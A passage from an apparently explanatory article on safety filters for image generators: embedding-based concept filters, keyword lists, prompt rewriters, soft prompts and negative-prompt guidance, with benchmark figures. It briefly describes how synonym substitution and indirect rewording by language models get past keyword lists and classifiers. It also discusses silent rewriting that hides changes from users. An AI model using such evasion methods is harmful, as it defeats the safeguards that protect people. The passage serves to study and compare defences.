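The third step is contrastive training, which teaches the layer to pull some pairs of embeddings together and push others apart. The researchers trained it on batches of 64 concepts, each with one unsafe prompt and its safe rewrite. The training pulls "murder" towards "a man gets murdered" and pushes it away from the other 63 unsafe prompts and all 64 safe ones. The safe rewrite of the murder prompt is the most useful contrast, because the two share nearly everything except the murder. Without the safe prompts in training, Latent Guard was much worse at recognising synonyms. Training changes only the added layer and took about half an hour on one graphics card.

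Finally, the software measures the cosine distance between each concept's embedding and the prompt's embedding for that concept. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The software refuses the prompt if any of these distances is below a fixed threshold.

This example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones have many more. Suppose the concept "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and the distance threshold is 0.4. If the tabby prompt's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), its cosine with "cat" is 0.8 and its distance is 0.2, so the software refuses it. If the teacup prompt's embedding is (0.28, 0.96), its distance is 0.72, so it passes, although substring matching would have blocked it.

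An operator can still add a concept by typing it, as with a blacklist. The software runs the new entry through the encoder once and stores the result, with no retraining.

### How Latent Guard compares with a plain blacklist

Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with a substring-matching blacklist of the same concepts and with a language model that classified the prompts without a list. The table shows how often each one correctly classified CoPro's test prompts as safe or unsafe. For the synonym tests, a language model had replaced the concept word in the unsafe prompts with a synonym.

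| Test prompts | Blacklist | Language model | Latent Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts used in training, exact word | 80.5% | 74.7% | 86.8% |
| Concepts used in training, synonym | 54.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% |
| New concepts, exact word | 89.5% | 74.6% | 86.7% |
| New concepts, synonym | 48.2% | 75.7% | 82.4% |

When prompts used synonyms for the listed words, the blacklist did about as well as random guessing, while Latent Guard lost only about 4 points. Latent Guard also did almost as well on concepts that were not in its training data as on those that were, which matters to an operator who needs to add a new entry immediately.

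In the tests with exact words, every unsafe prompt should contain a listed word, so the blacklist should have caught them all. If it did, its only errors were safe prompts that it blocked. Half the prompts were safe, so an overall error rate of 19.5% would mean that it blocked about 39% of the safe ones. With the new concepts, the share is 21%. A blacklist has no training, so the lower share can't be due to the concepts being new. The list for the new concepts had 145 entries instead of 578, and a shorter list has fewer chances to match a safe prompt by accident.

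Liu and colleagues used one threshold throughout, though Latent Guard could have scored higher with a threshold suited to each test. They also report the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the system ranks a random unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one. For familiar concepts, the AUC was 98.5% with exact words and 91.4% with synonyms. On prompts altered by an automatic attack, Latent Guard's accuracy stayed above 80%, the blacklist's was again close to chance, and the language model's was slightly higher than Latent Guard's.

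The comparison with the language model is out of date, because that model had only seven billion parameters and was far weaker than those that large services now use for moderation. Latent Guard's speed advantage is more likely to last. The language model took 383 milliseconds to check a prompt, while Latent Guard added about 1 millisecond to check it against 578 concepts, because the generator has to run the text encoder anyway. Even with 3,000 concepts, Latent Guard needed at most about 35 milliseconds.

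Editing a list of concepts is less predictable than editing a list of words. When the researchers removed 90% of the entries, accuracy on the new concepts with exact words fell from 86.7% to 62.0%, as one would expect. On the training concepts, it fell only from 86.8% to 81.0%. The system evidently still caught many prompts about the deleted concepts, perhaps because they were close to entries that remained. An operator who deletes "alcoholic" after a complaint may therefore find that the system still blocks the same prompts. The operator can see which entry a prompt was too close to, but not why it was too close.

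### What CoPro counts as unsafe

CoPro's labels record whether a prompt contains a harmful concept, not whether it produces a harmful picture. One of its unsafe prompts describes an alcoholic woman slumped in a chair with an empty bottle, a scene found in many novels. When the researchers generated pictures from the unsafe test prompts, Q16 and a nudity detector flagged only 23% of them. Detectors trained on photographs may miss some harm in generated pictures, but hardly enough to account for the other 77%. A system that scores well on CoPro has learned to recognise harmful concepts, so it could refuse many prompts that would have produced harmless pictures.

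The safe prompts are probably also too easy. Liu and colleagues told the language model to make its rewrites "very positive", so a kiss replaces a murder. CoPro therefore probably contains few of the cases that are hard for real filters, such as a museum display about a murder trial or a leaflet on alcoholism. The researchers also told Mixtral not to write captions that merely quote the concept word. Their example of a bad caption has a civil rights protester holding a sign with "fascism" crossed out. Latent Guard was therefore not trained to tell a protest against fascism from a celebration of it. The prompt for a garden with "no cat in sight" would probably still fail for the same reason, since it names the concept.

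Latent Guard did less well in two tests with prompts from outside CoPro. On *Unsafe Diffusion*, an earlier collection of safe and unsafe prompts, it was right 79.4% of the time and the blacklist 47.2%. On I2P mixed with harmless photo captions, the figures were 70.1% and 48.5%. Latent Guard's threshold was adjusted to each collection, which a new service couldn't do without labelled prompts of its own. Its advantage over the blacklist is too large for that adjustment to explain, but an error on 3 prompts in 10 is a lot for a filter that refuses people outright.

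Liu and colleagues also generated pictures from the *Unsafe Diffusion* prompts, counting each refused prompt as a blank image. The detectors flagged 47.1% of the pictures with no filter, 31.5% with the blacklist, 13.8% with the language model and 2.9% with Latent Guard. A low figure does not show that a filter sorts prompts accurately, because refusing every prompt would reduce the figure to zero. Latent Guard misclassified about a fifth of these prompts, yet few flagged pictures got through, so a good part of its errors were probably refusals of harmless prompts.

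The Latent Guard paper recommends running the word list first and using Latent Guard on whatever passes, with further safeguards during and after generation. It acknowledges that the result depends heavily on which concepts the operator lists, and that prompts written by a language model may differ from those of real users. Each text encoder also needs its own trained layer. With the encoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy on synonyms for new concepts fell from 82.4% to 77.0%.

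### A benchmark on which the word list wins

Plain keyword matching beat every other single filter in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. The benchmark contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, including logos, cartoon characters and political figures as well as sex and violence. The researchers made two pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted a prompt as a failure if either showed the risky content. The table gives the share of failures with different filters, for all categories together and for three of them.

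| Filter | All | Explicit sexual content | Cartoon characters | "Other" disturbing content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 29.4% |
| Trained text classifier | 17.0% | 1.3% | 58.8% | 39.3% |
| Both, plus two image classifiers | 8.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 26.2% |

The two image classifiers did much worse alone, with failure rates of 51.0% and 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to spot in the prompt than in the image, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson from I2P.

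Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams obtained their prompts. I2P's researchers used prompts as users had written them, however vague, and selected them by their pictures. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o polish their prompts to make the risky meaning clear, then discarded those whose pictures didn't show the intended content. A prompt that states its subject clearly is likely to contain the word for it. Zhang's team also found that existing keyword lists covered too few of their categories, so they wrote a new list for the benchmark, category by category. The 11.9% is therefore the result of using a carefully made list on plainly worded requests, and is probably close to the best case.

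The categories fit this explanation fairly well. The list worked best for forbidden things with names, such as brands, drugs and cartoon characters. It left far more failures among disturbing pictures, which people can describe in many different ways. Political figures are an exception, with 17.8% failures even though they all have names. The text classifier had trouble with cartoon characters because its makers designed it to find sexual and other offensive content, and a request for a famous cartoon princess contains none.

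Prompts written to defeat the filters reversed part of the ranking. Attacks that replaced revealing words got past the keyword list but had little success against the text classifier, which still detected the meaning. Attacks that used a language model to express the request indirectly were more successful against the classifier. Combining all the filters helped, though some attacks still succeeded.

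Zhang and colleagues tested the filters only on risky prompts, so their benchmark doesn't show whether the keyword list that reached 11.9% would refuse many harmless requests or hardly any.

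## How does prompt rewriting make a request safe, and what does it change?

A filter, whether it matches words or meanings, can only accept or refuse a prompt. Rewriting gives the user a picture instead of an error message, though it may not be quite the picture the user asked for.

### Names, brands and added details in DALL·E 3

The first well-documented case is DALL·E 3, which OpenAI launched inside ChatGPT in October 2023. Users wrote to ChatGPT, and GPT-4, the language model behind it, wrote the prompt for the image generator. This step was partly meant to turn vague requests into detailed prompts that give more interesting pictures, but OpenAI also used it to enforce its rules. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and added details about people the user had not described.

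OpenAI combined rewriting with other safeguards. ChatGPT could refuse a request, classifiers and blacklists checked the text, and an image classifier checked the finished picture. OpenAI chose to refuse requests for the styles of living artists, and supported this with a blacklist of names.

In OpenAI's examples, prompt rewriting replaced LeBron James with "a professional basketball player" and Kim Jong-un with "a political leader". Removing names doesn't always keep real people out of the images, though. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures from prompts that named nobody, such as one for "a famous pop-star".

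OpenAI tested the safeguards on public figures with two sets of 500 prompts. GPT-4 wrote the first set, which asked for public figures directly. With the early version, 2.5% of the pictures contained a public figure, and with the launch version none did. The second set came from early users and asked less directly, but OpenAI already knew these prompts were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image component blocked 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure and the remaining 36.5% or so produced a picture without one, so roughly one in fifty of the resulting pictures showed a public figure.

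Both tests measured all the safeguards together, so neither shows how much the rewriting contributed. The 36.5% probably includes prompts that rewriting made harmless, but it may also include some that wouldn't have produced a public figure on that attempt anyway.

OpenAI compared rewriting set-ups by how they described people, not by how much harm they stopped. Early users had generated pictures of mostly white, young and female people, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions to make it specify a wider variety of people. It also tried having a second language model revise ChatGPT's prompt. OpenAI scored each set-up on how closely its results followed the company's guidelines, and the scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

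| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second model | GPT-4 as second model | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Revised | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The second model helped far more than the revised instructions did, but OpenAI launched with the revised instructions alone, at 64.0, because another model would have added delay and complexity.

OpenAI acknowledges that automatic rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and go against what a user wants. In one of its examples, adding only the word "Japanese" to a prompt for an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed both the man and the park behind him. In another, the rewriter added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a prompt about tiny potato kings in a palace, because it applied the rule about describing people to a scene that had none.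 Google faced public criticism in 2024 over similar additions in its Gemini chatbot.

OpenAI did not rewrite innocent prompts that led to suggestive pictures, such as the one about a picnic. If the image classifier flagged a picture, the system resubmitted the same prompt with a setting that steered generation away from what the classifier would flag. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke such pictures, the share of suggestive results fell to 0.7%.

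### One request rewritten three ways

A rewriter can delete or replace part of a prompt, or add context that makes a harmful reading less likely. Suppose an operator wants no gore, its generator sometimes puts blood on swords, and the prompt is again "an oil painting of a tired knight cleaning his sword".

| Change | Rewritten prompt | What it keeps | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | an oil painting of a tired knight cleaning | the knight, his tiredness, the style | he may be mopping a floor |
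| Substitution | an oil painting of a tired knight polishing his helmet | the mood and the activity | the sword is gone |
| Added context | an oil painting of a tired knight cleaning his spotless sword in a sunny courtyard | everything the user typed | the courtyard is new, and the sword may still attract blood |

Deletion is the easiest change to check because the new prompt contains nothing the user didn't write, but it can remove the point of the picture. Substitution, which DALL·E 3 used for names, usually gives a coherent result. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much the replaced part mattered. A picture of a basketball player on a racehorse is still funny without the player's name, but a political cartoon about a particular leader loses its subject if the leader is replaced.

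Adding context looks like the most faithful method because it keeps every original word, but it still makes decisions for the user, who may have imagined the knight in a snowstorm rather than a courtyard. It also offers the weakest protection, because the sword stays in the prompt and would still violate a policy that banned swords altogether.

### What OpenAI documents about its 2026 models

Unlike the DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and 2.5 (September 2026) don't list prompt rewriting as a separate safeguard.

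In the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, a model reasons about the prompt and can search the web before generating an image. OpenAI trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones instead of carrying them out. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 6.7% of the images made in thinking mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary "instant" mode. Both rates were measured before filters removed any images.

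After filtering, the difference between the modes almost disappeared. Forbidden pictures that both the prompt check and the image check missed made up 0.84% of all images in thinking mode and 0.87% in instant mode. The filters caught 96.1% of the bad images from instant mode but only 87.5% from thinking mode, probably because thinking mode had already handled the plainly worded requests that filters catch most easily. Two safeguards add little to each other when they stop the same prompts. Thinking mode may still be better for users, since more of them get a picture, but OpenAI doesn't report how closely those pictures matched the requests.

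It is also unclear why the larger Images 2.5 model drew safe pictures for most such prompts, including 90.4% of the political ones. OpenAI doesn't separate cases in which the system changed the request from those in which the generator drew something milder than the prompt described. When a model produces images itself, as GPT-4o does, there may be no rewritten prompt to compare with the original.

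### POSI: training a language model to rewrite

Researchers outside the companies have described their rewriters in much more detail. *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents POSI, which takes only the user's prompt and returns a new one, so an operator can put it in front of any generator. The rewriter is LLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter language model that the researchers trained in two stages.

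For the first stage, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a few handwritten examples of harmful prompts paired with cleaned-up versions. GPT-3.5 then rewrote prompts from I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that lead to inappropriate pictures. It refused some, which left 3,390 pairs, and they trained LLaMA on these to rewrite prompts the same way.

Imitation has a limit, because GPT-3.5 never saw what its rewrites produced. In the second stage, LLaMA rewrote 842 other I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made ten pictures from each rewrite, and software scored the results. A reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimization then adjusted LLaMA to make high-scoring rewrites more likely. The score, or reward, was

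reward = 5 × (1 − harm) + min(0.31, match) − penalty

Here "harm" is the Q16 classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the picture is inappropriate. "Match" is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the rewritten prompt. The penalty grows as the rewriter departs from what it learned in the first stage.

The formula gives safety far more weight than match. Reducing "harm" from 0.40 to 0.30 adds 0.5 to the reward, more than the match term can contribute. The match term compares the picture with the new prompt, not the user's. A rewriter that turned every request into "a bowl of fruit" would therefore score well on the first two terms, and only the penalty would discourage it. Wu and colleagues chose this design because it made training more stable, and they capped the match term because high values interfered with safety.

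The researchers tested POSI on 300 I2P prompts held out of training, 50 from each of six categories. Q16 and a nudity detector flagged 49% of the pictures made without a safeguard, 38% of those made with a rewriter that had only the first stage of training, and 24% of those made with the full version. Because POSI had been trained against Q16, the researchers repeated the test with a different classifier. It flagged 25% of the pictures without POSI and 13% with it, so the improvement wasn't limited to Q16. Adding POSI to a standard negative prompt reduced the flagged share from 27% to 13%.

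A BLIP score, which works much like a CLIP score, measured fidelity by comparing each picture with the user's original prompt. Adding POSI to safeguards that act during generation lowered this score by an average of 12%. Some loss is unavoidable, because a picture that leaves out the harmful content a prompt asked for should match that prompt less well. The average doesn't show how much of the drop comes from removing harmful content and how much from damage to the harmless parts of the picture.

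One of the paper's example prompts is for a famous actress in the style of *Bathing the Red Horse*, a Russian painting. POSI kept the actress and the painting and added that the picture shows "a serene moment". DALL·E 3's rules would have removed her name. Both systems rewrite prompts for safety, but POSI was trained using a classifier that checks whether a picture looks inappropriate, not whether it depicts a real person without consent.

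### Looking at a draft picture first

POSI rewrites a prompt without checking the image it would produce, so it can't determine whether the prompt needs changing. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first generates an image from the original prompt. A vision-language model, which takes both text and images as input, then examines the prompt and the image. It either keeps the image or writes a new prompt, and the process repeats for up to a fixed number of rounds.

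The training data paired each of the same 3,390 I2P prompts with a picture, and GPT-4.1 decided whether to keep the picture or rewrite the prompt. The rewriter was then trained by reinforcement learning. The reward was the picture's safety score plus the picture's CLIP similarity with the user's original prompt, which corrects the weakness in POSI's formula. The rewriter also got a bonus of 0.3 for keeping a picture. For example, if a rewrite would raise the reward from 0.9 to 1.1, the gain of 0.2 is less than the bonus, so keeping the picture earns a higher total.

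Jeon and colleagues tested two sizes of vision-language model on the same kind of I2P test set that Wu and colleagues used. The last column gives the share of prompts for which the rewriter accepted a picture within the allowed number of rounds.

| Rewriter | Pictures flagged | BLIP score | Chose to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| POSI | 24% | 0.230 | – |
| Small model, 1 round | 18% | 0.233 | 7.9% |
| Small model, 3 rounds | 13% | 0.212 | 14.8% |
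| Larger model, 1 round | 19% | 0.245 | 36.8% |
| Larger model, 3 rounds | 16% | 0.239 | 89.0% |

After one round, both models gave safer pictures than POSI, and the pictures matched the prompt at least as well. Further rounds made the small model's pictures even safer, but they matched users' requests less closely, a decline that was smaller for the larger model.

The detectors flagged 49% of the pictures made without a safeguard, so by that standard about half of the first drafts needed no change. The small model kept only 8% of the drafts. It therefore rewrote many prompts that had already produced an acceptable picture, the fault Jeon and colleagues had set out to fix. The labels may be partly responsible, because GPT-4.1's instructions described it as "extremely conservative" with "zero tolerance for questionable content".

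The method also takes a lot of computation. With three rounds, if the rewriter never chooses to keep a picture, the method generates four images for that prompt, the draft and three revisions. This happened for about 85% of prompts with the small model.

### Deciding which prompts to rewrite

Another way to protect harmless prompts is to rewrite only those that a filter has flagged. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes VALOR, a system that detects unsafe prompts, rewrites them and then verifies the result. It needs no training because it gives written instructions to an existing language model.

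VALOR first runs three checks on the prompt. One looks for blacklisted words, and another measures how close the prompt's meaning is to a set of unsafe phrases. The third looks for combinations of a sensitive place and an unsuitable act that might each be fine separately. The researchers' example is pole dancing, which they consider acceptable at a party but not in a session of Congress.

Another module analyses the prompt's grammar to find prohibitions, since a prompt such as "naked running is forbidden" can produce naked runners. A language model can then rewrite the prohibition as something the generator can draw, perhaps a warning sign. A rewriter with this kind of check could also help the bird-watchers, whose blacklist can only refuse the prompt "an empty garden with no cat in sight". The rewriter could change it to "an empty garden".

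VALOR gives its language model different instructions for each kind of problem. If the finished picture still fails a safety check, VALOR adds a phrase to the prompt asking for an artistic illustration and generates the picture again.

Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR on I2P's sexual prompts and on prompts collected from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive material. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of safe pictures rose from 67.9% to 92.7% on the I2P prompts and from 83.2% to 99.6% on the 4chan prompts. On harmless captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the CLIP score was 24.65 with and without VALOR, as one would expect if the checks let nearly all of the captions through unchanged. The language model added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

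On the sexual prompts, the CLIP score rose slightly, from 26.70 to 27.69. This would be surprising if the score compared the pictures with the original requests, since VALOR had removed much of what those requests described. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the system preserved what users wanted.

The researchers also tested VALOR with its parts removed one at a time, using 412 prompts about behaviour in sensitive places. When they removed detection and rewrote every prompt, VALOR missed no harmful prompts but had a false positive rate of 100%. That rate is close to true by definition, because rewriting every prompt means treating every harmless one as a problem. With all its parts, VALOR wrongly flagged 6.5% of the harmless prompts and missed 11.2% of the harmful ones. In the main results for the same pair of models, these rates were 0.0% and 11.0%, so the false positive rate is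 uncertain.

Even when detection works well, rewriting can remove much of what a flagged prompt asked for. The instructions for sexual and violent content forbid the language model from using words such as "zombie" or "blood" and tell it to use "artistic expressions or fantasy metaphors" instead, so a poster for a zombie film would lose its zombies. The check on places causes a similar problem for satire, which often puts undignified behaviour in a dignified place. Without any safeguard, the image checker passed at least 84.9% of the pictures from the 412 prompts as safe, although the researchers had labelled about 63% of the prompts as violations. Either the checker can't recognise this kind of offence, or many of the pictures weren't very offensive.

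More recent work also aims to leave safe prompts alone. In *SPOT* (2026), a language model proposes several rewrites of a risky prompt, the software searches them for a safer one close to the original, and a vision-language model checks the resulting picture. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the report on an open image generator, describes a rewriter that clarifies vague requests and cleans up unsafe ones in the same step. Its developers argue that a well-designed rewriter can always return the prompt unchanged, so rewriting "can only help and never hurt". That holds only if the rewriter recognises when to leave a prompt unchanged, and Jeon and colleagues' small model had that option but rarely used it.

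### Changing the embeddings instead of the words

A safeguard can also change the prompt's embeddings without changing its words. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a few learned embeddings to the end of every prompt. These "soft prompts" act like extra words but don't correspond to any real word. PromptGuard uses one for each of four categories of content: sexual, violent, political and disturbing.

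The researchers collected 789 harmful prompts and generated a picture from each. They then used an image-editing method to make a safe version of each picture that kept the rest of the scene, for instance by putting clothes on a naked person. They also prepared 200 harmless prompts with pictures. Training left the generator itself unchanged and adjusted only the soft prompt. For harmful prompts, the quantity to minimise was in essence

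loss = −λ × (error on the unsafe picture) + (1 − λ) × (error on the safe picture)

The error is the gap between the model's noise prediction and the true noise. Minimising the loss makes the model worse at recovering the unsafe picture from noise and better at recovering the safe one. The number λ balances these two aims. For harmless prompts, the soft prompt was trained only to keep noise predictions accurate, so that it would do as little damage as possible.

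On harmful prompts from I2P and a second collection, PromptGuard reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 39.2% to 5.8%. Measured with a different detector, the share fell from 38.5% to 6.2%. PromptGuard was least effective on political content, where 12.2% of pictures were still unsafe. Its soft prompt applies to every request, so its effect on harmless requests matters more than VALOR's does. On COCO captions, the CLIP score fell from 26.52 to 25.96.

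Yuan and colleagues ran POSI on the same prompts, and it did much worse than in its developers' own test. It reduced unsafe pictures only to 27.9%, and political ones hardly at all (from 36.2% to 34.7%). POSI was trained on I2P, which has no political category, so it had not learned to change such prompts. It also lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions to 25.00, which suggests that it rewrote them needlessly. Generating a picture took 6.15 seconds with POSI and 1.39 with PromptGuard, which was almost as fast as using no safeguard. The comparison comes from PromptGuard's developers, who had an incentive to tune their own method more carefully, but the differences are large.

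PromptGuard also trades some of a picture's match to harmless captions for safety. With a soft prompt for sexual content alone, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.7 cut unsafe pictures from 38.5% to 3.5%, but the CLIP score on harmless captions dropped to 23.84. Results in between were erratic, with 12.0% unsafe at λ = 0.4 and 30.5% at 0.5, so an operator would have to test a setting before choosing it. Adding a fifth soft prompt, for self-harm, reduced unsafe pictures in that category from 14.5% to 10.3% and lowered the CLIP score by another 0.28. These small losses might add up if an operator kept adding categories.

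*SAFREE* (2024) requires no training. It moves a prompt's embeddings away from the region that represents a set of unwanted concepts, while trying to keep them close to the rest of the request. The paper reports relative reductions in unsafe pictures of 48% on Stable Diffusion XL and 47% on Stable Diffusion 3, two newer models with quite different designs. About half of the unsafe pictures therefore remained.

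Zhao and colleagues tested SAFREE and VALOR with Stable Diffusion 1.4. On I2P's sexual prompts, 92.2% of pictures were safe with SAFREE and 92.7% with VALOR. But SAFREE had more effect on ordinary pictures. On COCO captions, it lowered the CLIP score from 24.65 to 23.90 and raised FID from 17.04 to 19.96, whereas VALOR made neither measure worse.

Both embedding methods need access to the text encoder, so only the operator of a service or someone with the model's files can use them. A rewriter such as POSI also works with a generator that accepts only text.

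### Rewriting without telling the user

The main argument for rewriting a prompt is that blocking it is less helpful to the user. Wu and colleagues complain that refusals make a service less usable, and Zhao and colleagues regard blanket refusals and blacked-out images as a failure to help. Rewriting is also a possible remedy for over-blocking, because when a filter flags a harmless prompt by mistake, a slightly altered picture is often better than none.

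Rewriting can mislead users, who may not know that their prompt was changed. Suppose a history teacher asks for soldiers after a gas attack in the First World War, and a rewriter changes this to soldiers resting in a field. She may notice the mismatch and conclude that the generator is bad at history, or she may miss it and give her pupils a false picture of the war. A refusal would have been annoying, but she would have known to look for a photograph instead.

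Silent rewriting also makes a filter's errors harder to measure. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 harmless prompts. If the service refuses them, its refusal rate is 5%, which outsiders can discover by sending test prompts. If it rewrites them instead, the refusal rate is zero, although 50 prompts still didn't produce what the users asked for. Someone would have to compare each picture with its prompt to find these errors.

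Zhao and colleagues say that image generators should be helpful, harmless and honest, and they define an honest picture as one that is faithful to the user's intent. By that definition, a rewrite that removes something the user wanted is a little dishonest, even if the reason is good. A notice that the prompt was changed would largely solve this, but VALOR's pipeline doesn't include one.

Showing users the rewritten prompt has almost no downside. OpenAI's programming interface for DALL·E 3 returned it along with the picture, so developers could compare it with the original. Like naming a blacklisted word, this also helps people who are probing the filter, but they already look for changes by comparing their pictures with their prompts. A line saying that the system changed her request would help the teacher most.

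PromptGuard and SAFREE leave the words of a prompt unchanged and alter only its numerical representation, so there is no rewritten text to show users. The operator could tell them that a safety adjustment applies, but not which part of a particular request it altered.

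## How does a negative prompt act during generation?

At each step of generation, a negative prompt changes the calculation that combines two noise predictions into one, without altering the user's prompt or its embeddings.

### A fix for extra limbs

Negative prompts began as a way to get better-looking pictures. In August 2022, a pseudonymous developer, AUTOMATIC1111, released a free interface for Stable Diffusion, and later added a second text box for things the user did not want to see. The developer claims in the feature's manual page to have been the first to use the method, "as far as I know". Users liked it because it removed common deformities such as extra limbs, and because it used none of the 75 tokens available for the ordinary prompt.

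Adding negative prompts required only a small change to the program. Classifier-free guidance already ran the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty text, and the new code replaced the empty text with the user's negative prompt. In the manual's example, the prompt describes a castle in a forest and the negative prompt is "grainy, fog". At each step, the program compares the predictions for the two prompts, then moves the picture towards the castle and away from graininess and fog.

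Researchers disagree about whom to credit for the rule. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) credits "the community", while *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a blog post. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (Golan, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2022 paper on Google's Imagen. A closely related rule appeared in June 2022, before AUTOMATIC1111's interface existed, in work on combining several concepts in one picture.

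### The replacement rule

The formula for ordinary guidance is

guided = unconditional + s × (prompt − unconditional)

Replacing both unconditional terms with the prediction for the negative prompt gives the standard rule:

guided = negative + s × (prompt − negative)

Multiplying this out shows how much each prediction counts:

guided = s × prompt − (s − 1) × negative

At a guidance scale of 7.5, a common setting, the program multiplies the prompt's prediction by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the negative prompt's prediction. The network still runs twice per step, so a negative prompt requires no more computation than ordinary guidance.

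At s = 1 the negative term disappears, so the negative prompt has no effect. Fast generators such as Flux Schnell are trained to finish a picture in one to eight steps, and Guo and Du explain that they usually run without guidance, which amounts to s = 1. Forcing guidance on them works badly. When the researchers prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo for a Canadian winter landscape in four steps, with s = 2.8 and "lake" as the negative prompt, the lake stayed and the trees were oversaturated.

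### Subtracting a separately weighted term

The other common form keeps the unconditional prediction and gives the negative prompt a weight of its own. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, write it as

guided = prompt − λ × (negative − unconditional)

where λ sets the strength of the push. The term in brackets is the difference that the negative prompt makes compared with an empty one. Combining this with ordinary guidance gives

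guided = unconditional + s × (prompt − unconditional) − λ × (negative − unconditional)

An operator can now strengthen the push away from the negative prompt without also exaggerating the main prompt, or switch it off by setting λ = 0. This method requires a third run of the network at each step, so a 50-step picture takes 150 runs instead of 100.

Setting λ = s − 1 in the separately weighted form cancels the unconditional terms and gives exactly the replacement rule. In the replacement rule, the guidance scale therefore sets the weight on the negative prompt. At s = 7.5, that weight is 6.5, which is rather heavy.

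With λ = s, the result is instead the rule from June 2022, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, derived from probabilities. (This is not the Liu of Latent Guard.) They wanted pictures x that fit one description and not another, and started from

p(x | prompt, not negative) ∝ p(x) × p(prompt | x) / p(negative | x)

Here p(prompt | x) is the probability that picture x fits the prompt. Bayes' rule makes it proportional to p(x | prompt) / p(x), and the same goes for the negative prompt. After substitution, the two extra copies of p(x) cancel:

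p(x | prompt, not negative) ∝ p(x) × p(x | prompt) / p(x | negative)

A noise prediction corresponds, up to a scaling factor, to the slope of the logarithm of one of these probabilities. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition and division into subtraction, so the combined prediction is

guided = unconditional + w × (prompt − negative)

with a weight w that the researchers added to control the strength.

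The derivation's first line is a weak point. The probability that a picture does *not* show blood is 1 − p(blood | x), but the formula divides by p(blood | x) instead. Suppose a change to the picture lowers the probability of blood from 1% to 0.1%. The probability of no blood rises only from 99% to 99.9%, but dividing by p(blood | x) gives the changed picture ten times the weight. The formula therefore keeps favouring changes that make blood less likely, even when the picture almost certainly shows none.

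Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the negation of a concept can be ill-defined. The opposite of "dark" might be "bright", but random noise isn't dark either. They therefore always pair a negated concept with a wanted one, so that the result still looks like a picture.

### An example with two coordinates

A toy model illustrates the effect on harmless prompts. Suppose a noise prediction had only two numbers, one for the requested subject and one for the unwanted content, here blood. A positive number means the step strengthens the corresponding content. The empty prompt gives (0, 0), the negative prompt "blood" gives (0, 1), and the guidance scale is 7.5.

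The prompt about the knight and his sword is at (1, 0.4), because the model associates swords with some blood. Ordinary guidance multiplies this by 7.5, which gives (7.5, 3.0). With the negative prompt, the result is

(0, 1) + 7.5 × (1 − 0, 0.4 − 1) = (0, 1) + (7.5, −4.5) = (7.5, −3.5)

The pull towards the knight is unchanged, but the pull towards blood is now a push away from it. The table adds a harmless prompt for a teapot and one for a bloody battlefield. Its last column uses the separately weighted form with λ = 3.

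| Prompt | Its prediction | Ordinary guidance | Replacement rule | Separate weight, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight cleaning his sword | (1, 0.4) | (7.5, 3.0) | (7.5, −3.5) | (7.5, 0) |
| teapot | (1, 0) | (7.5, 0) | (7.5, −6.5) | (7.5, −3.0) |
| bloody battlefield | (1, 0.9) | (7.5, 6.75) | (7.5, 0.25) | (7.5, 3.75) |

The teapot ends up furthest from blood, at −6.5, although it had none to remove, because the rule subtracts 6.5 from every prompt, whatever it contains. A smaller weight shifts the teapot less but leaves more blood on the battlefield. With λ = 3 the knight comes out exactly right, but only because 3 happens to match the amount of blood in his prompt. Choi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in real generators, where a fixed weight distorts harmless details even when the unwanted content is absent.

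The battlefield image still contains a little blood under the replacement rule. It would contain more if the main prompt called for blood as strongly as the negative prompt does. If the predictions for the two prompts were identical, the rule would return the negative prediction, a failure that Jain and colleagues call guidance collapse.

Real predictions contain thousands of numbers, none of which stands for blood. The prediction for "blood" also involves red, skin and probably much else, so pushing away from it can alter a red cloak. In the toy model, moving the negative prompt to (0.2, 1) would reduce the knight's coordinate from 7.5 to 6.2. The toy model also covers only one step. A real generator makes new predictions from the altered picture at the next step, and these may partly undo the push or add to it.

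### Negative words take effect late

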